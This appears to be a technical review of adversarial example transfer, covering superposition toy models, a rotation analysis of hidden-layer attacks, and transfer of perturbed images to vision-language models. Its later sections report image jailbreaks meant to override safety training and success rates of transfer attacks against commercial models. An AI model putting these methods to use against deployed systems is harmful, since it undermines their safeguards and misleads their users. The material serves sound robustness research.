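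*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. It also suggested that adversarial examples might transfer because correlations between features lead different networks to arrange their features alike. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task simple enough to work through by hand.

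### Seven directions in a plane

The input is a list of numbers divided into equal groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Most numbers are zero, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. After any perturbation, the researchers can find the true class by adding up each group again. With photographs, they have to assume that a small change doesn't alter the true class.

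The network maps the input to a representation h with m dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and then computes a score for each class from h. In the main version, both steps are linear. After training, all the inputs in group j move h in roughly the same direction, vⱼ, and the score for class j is the dot product vⱼ·h.

Suppose there are seven classes and two dimensions, with the class directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are about 51° apart, so their cosine is 0.62. The table shows how raising each group's sum by 1 changes the score for class 2 relative to that for class 1.

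| Group raised | Change in class 2's score minus class 1's |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.38 |
| 3 | +0.85 |
| 4 | +0.68 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.68 |
| 7 | −0.85 |

The best way to make the network output 2 instead of 1 is to raise group 3 or lower group 7, although neither group affects which of the first two sums is larger. Raising group 3 rotates the representation around the circle, away from spoke 1 and past spoke 2.

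On an input whose first group adds up to 1.0, its second to 0.8 and the others to zero, the network scores class 1 at 1.499 and class 2 at 1.423, so it answers correctly. Raising group 3 by 0.1 changes the scores to 1.477 and 1.486, and the network answers class 2 even though group 1 still has the largest sum. Raising group 2 alone can't produce an adversarial example on this input, because the scores become equal only after an increase of 0.2, which also makes the two sums equal.

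### Comparing attacks with the formula

For an attack from class a to class b with a limited Euclidean length, the best perturbation is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(v_b − v_a)

where W is the matrix that turns inputs into the representation. Each input changes in proportion to its entry in a table like the one above. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations had an average cosine of zero.

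This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the input gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. An independent replication posted in 2026 obtained cosines of about 1.00 and found the same agreement in networks with as many dimensions as classes, where the attacks followed the formula but failed. In the same replication, random perturbations that happened to fool the network had cosines of 0.21 to 0.64 with the formula, so comparing attacks with random perturbations in general is too easy a test.

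### Taking the superposition away

Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. When the directions are perpendicular and equal in length, each class's score depends only on its own group's sum, so an attacker can change the network's answer only by changing the input's true class.

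They also kept two dimensions and increased the number of classes. With uncorrelated inputs and a budget of 0.5, accuracy under attack was 100% for two classes, 99.4% for four, 62.9% for six and 24.9% for eight. Adding classes also gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, so this test alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. In a third test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between two other classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula requires.

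The replication confirmed the trend. In two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 100% with two classes to 18.7% with eight. With six classes, however, the replicators' networks kept 50.4% accuracy, compared with 31.0% in the original work. The replicators attributed the difference to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. The ratio of classes to dimensions therefore doesn't determine vulnerability by itself.

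### Correlated inputs, similar arrangements

Seven evenly spaced spokes can appear in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images. If the data don't favor any order, two networks will usually learn different ones. Raising group 3 then pushes one network towards class 2 and the other towards a different class.

Correlations in the data can favour a particular order. Stevinson and colleagues compared three kinds of training data. In the first, inputs were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together. In the third, classes formed a ring, and nearby classes tended to be active together. Every network had seven classes, two dimensions and more than 95% accuracy on clean inputs, and the two networks in each pair had different random seeds.

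To compare how two networks arrange their features, the researchers calculated the cosine between every pair of feature directions within each network, then correlated the two sets of cosines. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 25 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

| Training data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23 ± 0.14 | 18% ± 9 |
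| Paired | 0.47 ± 0.32 | 32% ± 20 |
| Ring | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 94% ± 12 |

The replication found the same ordering, though its values for paired and ring data differed because it used different settings.

Networks trained on correlated data were often easier to fool, which could raise transfer even without a shared arrangement of features. With eight classes and a budget of 0.1, accuracy under attack was 34.8% for correlated data and 56.3% for independent data. But with four classes the two kinds of network were about equally robust, at 88.7% and 88.1%, so fragility can't explain why transfer was 98.5% for correlated data and 9.8% for independent data.

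A short proof shows why similar arrangements are enough. Suppose the second network's directions are the first's after a rotation or reflection Q, so that W′ = QW and v′ = Qv. Its best perturbation is then

(QW)ᵀ(Qv_b − Qv_a) = WᵀQᵀQ(v_b − v_a) = Wᵀ(v_b − v_a)

because QᵀQ is the identity. The two networks' internal numbers may look nothing alike, yet the same change to the input is best against both. Since this perturbation is also a gradient, the result gives one reason why separately trained networks can have aligned gradients.

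It is less clear why correlations produce a particular arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that networks place features that are often active together where they interfere least. The replicators found this only when the network had spare dimensions. In a tight bottleneck, paired features moved towards each other and could merge into one direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that store which words occur in passages of internet text. It reports that interference between correlated features can be constructive in these networks, so that words which often appear together reinforce each other. The transfer result does not depend on the explanation, because it requires only that two networks arrive at the same arrangement.

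### A bottleneck added to an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues then trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They froze each network and replaced its final layer with a linear bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, followed by scores for the ten classes. The table gives results for max-norm PGD. The third column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images.

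| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Share of accuracy kept, budget 0.01 | Transfer, budget 0.01 | Transfer, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 42.1% | 25.4% |

Narrower bottlenecks made the networks more vulnerable and mostly increased transfer, and a ResNet-18 followed the same trends. But transfer was still 42.1% and 25.4% with a ten-dimensional bottleneck, which has room for ten perpendicular class directions. At a budget of 0.05, even the networks with the widest bottleneck kept only 10.5% of their clean accuracy. Most of the vulnerability, and more than half of the transfer, therefore did not depend on fitting the ten classes into fewer than ten dimensions at the final bottleneck. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, but the experiment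 did not vary it.

Some of the increase in transfer may also come from ordinary errors. The networks with two dimensions misclassified 46% of clean images. The paper describes a correction for this in accuracy under attack, but not in the transfer rates. The transfer rates fall as the attack budget grows, the reverse of the usual pattern. The attack stopped as soon as the source network's answer changed, so a larger budget mainly added images on which the source was harder to fool.

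The bottlenecks arranged the ten classes similarly across random seeds, for example placing cats next to dogs. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the networks having difficulty distinguishing the same pairs of classes. When the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were about equally far apart, in an order that changed from seed to seed. The explanation may therefore not extend to large pretrained classifiers, at least if it relies on the arrangement of classes in the last layer.

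Stevinson and colleagues also did a preliminary study of how attacks change the internal features of a CLIP transformer, but they did not measure transfer there. The evidence linking shared arrangement to transfer therefore comes mainly from the synthetic task.

### Vulnerability without superposition

Superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it isn't necessary. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, and these features are perpendicular. Small perturbations made of waves at those frequencies still caused errors. For the sum 0 + 0, PGD found a perturbation of length 0.17 that caused an error, and the researchers built one of length 0.22 directly from the frequencies. Changing only a single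 input value required a perturbation of length at least 0.97.

Networks trained from other seeds learned different frequencies, and none of these attacks transferred to them. As with the XOR dataset, two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. Here the models had the same architecture and training task, but the task allowed several equally good solutions.

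### A mechanism for non-robust features

Stevinson and colleagues offer superposition as an alternative to explanations that treat fragile patterns as fixed properties of the data. In the synthetic task, the same data produce a vulnerable network or a robust one depending on how many dimensions the network has, so the data alone can't be the cause. But the two accounts are compatible. The vulnerable network's score for class 2 predicts the label on ordinary inputs and a small perturbation can reverse it, so it meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Superposition makes the score fragile, and the correlations explain why another network's score is fragile in the same way.

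Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition can also explain why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the seven-spoke example, a single perturbation from class 1 to class 2 mostly changes groups 3 and 7. But the average perturbation towards class 2, taken over all six starting classes, raises group 2 the most, and its overall pattern matches the source network's score for class 2. A new network trained on many such examples could therefore learn a rule that works on ordinary inputs. This prediction follows from the formula, and running the relabelling experiment on the synthetic task would test it.

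### Evidence from larger classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in an ordinary classifier, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features at a time. Higher reconstruction error suggests more superposition. On ImageNet ResNet-18s, the error was lower for networks with stronger adversarial training. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 features, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for one-step examples.

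Both findings fit the theory, but adversarial training changes much else about a network, including its smoothness and which patterns it uses. Reduced superposition could be a side effect of the training rather than the reason for the robustness. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can make a network more robust while increasing the number of features it effectively uses. The number rose on simple tasks with ample capacity and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. They conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis did find that adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

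A direct test would change the superposition in a large classifier while keeping its accuracy, training data and smoothness the same, and then measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis say no method for this exists yet. A test of transfer could begin without such a method. Researchers would have to identify corresponding features in separately trained networks that have no added bottleneck, measure how similarly those features interfere, and use the result to predict which pairs of networks share adversarial examples. The prediction would also have to be better than one based on gradient alignment, which is easier to measure and, in the linear toy network, contains the same information.

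## Attacks made on internal representations instead of pixels

The attacks described so far change a model's input. Someone with full access to a network can also add a perturbation to the output of a hidden layer and let the remaining layers finish the computation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that input perturbations can transfer between models, but that perturbations of a hidden representation do not unless the two models' representations are geometrically aligned.

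Researchers studied attacks on internal representations to explain a negative result. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had looked for images that make a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, ignore its safety training. These images worked on the models used to make them but on almost no others, although adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers.

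### A rotation that leaves the output unchanged

Suppose network A turns an input into two hidden numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and computes the score 2h₁ + h₂. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Network B computes the same two numbers but rotates them by 90°, to (−h₂, h₁). Its final weights are A's weights, (2, 1), rotated by the same angle, which gives (−1, 2). B's score is therefore

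(−1)(−h₂) + 2h₁ = 2h₁ + h₂

and the two networks agree on every possible input.

For an image with h = (1, −1), both scores are 1. An attacker alters the image so that A's hidden numbers change by δ = (−0.6, −0.3), to (0.4, −1.3), and A's score drops to −0.5. B rotates the altered numbers to (1.3, 0.4), and its score is −1.3 + 0.8 = −0.5, the same as A's, so the input attack transfers perfectly.

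Now the attacker leaves the image alone and adds δ directly to each hidden layer. A's score again drops to −0.5. B's hidden numbers change from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.7), and its score is −0.4 + 1.4 = 1, exactly what it was before. For other rotations the result would be different:

| Rotation in network B | B's score after adding δ to its hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 0° | −0.5 |
| 60° | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1.0 |
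| 180° | 2.5 |

The perturbation fools B only if the rotation is smaller than about 48° in either direction, which is true of about 27% of random rotations.

With more hidden numbers, the odds get much worse. If w is the source's final weights and Q the rotation, the share of the attack's effect that survives is

R = w·(Qw)/‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. For a random rotation in H dimensions, R averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, so the perturbation is as likely to help the victim as to harm it. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 numbers, which gives an average size of about 0.035. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect as falling exponentially with H, but their own formula has it falling like 1/√H. The exponential fall is in the chance of strong transfer:

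P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With H = 512, the chance that even a fifth of the effect survives, in either direction, is below 1 in 10,000.

The result for input attacks is less informative because it follows directly from the assumption that the networks agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Separately trained networks agree on most ordinary photographs. Transfer experiments measure whether they also agree on perturbed images, and Katzir and Elovici's MNIST networks mostly disagreed on those.

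### Ten copies of an image classifier

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make one, three, five or seven source networks put all 20 in another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, with max-norm limits from 0.25 to 1.0. They counted an attack as successful only when a network returned the chosen class.

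Pixel perturbations fooled the victim models about as often as they fooled the source models, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations could also fool their source models, but they had little or no success on the victims. At layer 1, however, some perturbations transferred to a degree, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged least that early. The contrast is clear but hard to quantify, because the paper presents the success rates in scatter plots without a table.

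Larger perturbation budgets raised attack success on the source networks without improving transfer, and adding source networks made no apparent difference. The rotation model predicts both results for hidden-layer attacks. A perturbation that works on seven randomly rotated networks is roughly an average of seven unrelated directions, and the direction that works on an eighth network is unrelated to all of them. The input gradients of different ImageNet networks are also nearly orthogonal, but their cosine similarities are positive on average, so combining sources can strengthen the component they share.

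The pixel budgets were very large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 would let the attacker replace the whole image, and 0.25 would allow changes of 64 brightness levels. If pixels were rescaled before entering the networks, as is common for CIFAR-10, 0.25 would still be about 16 levels. Perturbations of that size can contain recognisable parts of the chosen class, which any accurate network should respond to, and this may partly explain why the pixel attacks transferred. Equal budgets are also not comparable between pixels and hidden layers, because their values have different scales. It is fairer to compare attacks that were equally successful on their source networks, and among those the pixel attacks still transferred far better.

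The hidden-layer attacks could have failed because the networks order their hidden units differently, which is a simpler difference than a rotation. Reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights store the same feature in the same position. Raising the twelfth unit's activation might strengthen "fur" in one network and "wheel" in another. Gupta and colleagues added the perturbation without adjusting for such differences, so their experiment doesn't show that the ten networks learned different features. To test that, researchers would have to match up the networks' units using ordinary images and adjust the perturbation to match before adding it.

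An attacker can also choose pixel changes for their effect on a hidden layer, which is different from changing the hidden layer directly. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) reports that this improved targeted transfer, and interprets the result as a sign that well-trained networks have similar abstract representations. The adversarial examples that Springer and colleagues made with slightly robust source models also changed the victims' internal features through the pixels. In both cases the victim's own early layers process the change, just as network B itself rotates the altered numbers.

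### Two ways of measuring alignment

Gupta and colleagues measured alignment in two ways, which can give completely different results for the same pair of networks, as they do for A and B. One is the cosine between the two models' hidden vectors for the same input. For A and B it is zero on every input, because B's vector is always at a right angle to A's.

The other measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares how each model relates the inputs to one another. Let K be a table of the dot products between one model's hidden vectors for every pair of inputs, and L the same table for the other model. Then

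CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

where tr(KL) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so A and B have a CKA of exactly 1. Yet δ had no effect on B's score. A high CKA means that two models organise their inputs similarly, but it cannot show that a perturbation copied from one hidden layer to the other will work. The formula as printed also omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector first, and without that step a large offset common to all inputs would push the value towards 1.

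In language models, attacks on internal representations likewise rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they often transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

The vision-language models in the study have an image encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a projector that converts these into a form the language model can use, and a language model that writes the answer. Gupta and colleagues ran 100 CIFAR-10 images through several such models. They judged no two models' representations to be similar just after the projector, although CKA was high within some groups. By the final layer, models built on the same language model represented the images in nearly the same way. Perturbations added just after the projector transferred between models even though the representations there were dissimilar. Transfer therefore requires the models' later layers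 to process the perturbation in similar ways. This is consistent with the formula for R, which contains the weights that come after the hidden layer but not the hidden layer's values.

### Why images might not transfer

Gupta and colleagues conclude that images act on a vision-language model much like perturbations of its internal representation, because each model's projector encodes images differently. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, contrasts images with text, which enters through a shared set of discrete tokens. It also repeats the classifier result on ImageNet.

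This explanation conflicts with the rotation example. A perturbed image passes through the victim's own encoder and projector, and the victim's language model was trained on that projector's output. If two models differ only in how the projector arranges the features, as A and B do, image attacks should transfer perfectly. Image classifiers also have early layers that differ between networks, yet pixel attacks transfer between them. Dissimilar projectors alone therefore can't explain the failures. The models must also respond differently to the perturbed image as a whole.

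*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that attacks made of ordinary text also transfer better between models whose internal representations are more alike, so text attacks and attacks on representations do not differ sharply in this respect.

### Perturbed images against commercial models

Two studies found high transfer from open image encoders, mostly versions of CLIP, to large vision-language models. The researchers tried to make the target model describe something that was not in the picture. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial and six open models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, ten of which they class as frontier commercial systems.

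Both judged success the same way. The victim model describes the perturbed image and, separately, a real image of the attacker's target content. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counts as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses the same rule, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives results at a budget of 16/255.

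| Victim | Wang, Ma and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | – | 85.7% |

Nie and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 77.1% on the ten commercial models and 81.7% on the other 14. On six of the commercial models, the average fell from 81.4% at a perturbation limit of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

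An attack can count as a success without producing a close match. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' tests, the similarity ratings for all attempts, including failures, averaged 0.49 on GPT-5.4 and 0.72 on GPT-4o. Even if every failure on GPT-4o was rated 0, the successes there averaged no more than 0.78. The two columns are also not strictly comparable. Both studies ran an older attack, M-Attack-V2, against Gemini 3.1, and it succeeded 43.8% of the time in one study and 66.7% in the other.

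The effect is also large by other measures. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the original pictures, accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on perturbed ones. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports untargeted success rates of 67.5% on GPT-4o and 67.7% on Claude 3.5, where an attack succeeds if the caption no longer matches the image closely enough, as measured by CLIP.

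These results are compatible with the earlier failures because the attacks had different goals. To get a wrong description, an attacker only has to change what content the victim model detects in one picture. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would override a model's safety training for many requests. Gupta and colleagues noted this difference and suggested that the harder goal may produce perturbations more specific to one model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks with the harder goal can also transfer, and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to the source model. The broad claim that images behave like internal perturbations is therefore hard to maintain.

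The narrower claim, that transfer depends on alignment, fits the new results better but has rarely been tested directly. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. This is the order one would expect if transfer depended on similarity to CLIP, though the paper calls the figures preliminary. Nie and colleagues measured CKA between two CLIP encoders and two open victim models, and found that some pairs of late layers were more alike than the final layers. Two victim models are too few to tell whether CKA predicts attack success.

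*VEAttack* (2025) suggests that perturbations made on encoders taken from large models transfer poorly because different encoders' features form separate clusters. But networks A and B could also produce separate clusters, because B's hidden activations are a rotated copy of A's, even though input attacks transfer perfectly between them.

Some of the alignment may also come from models reusing CLIP. Nie and colleagues had their highest success rate, 95.5%, on LLaVA, whose image encoder is a version of CLIP. The makers of most commercial models do not disclose their encoders, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models were partly built from CLIP or came to resemble it through separate training.
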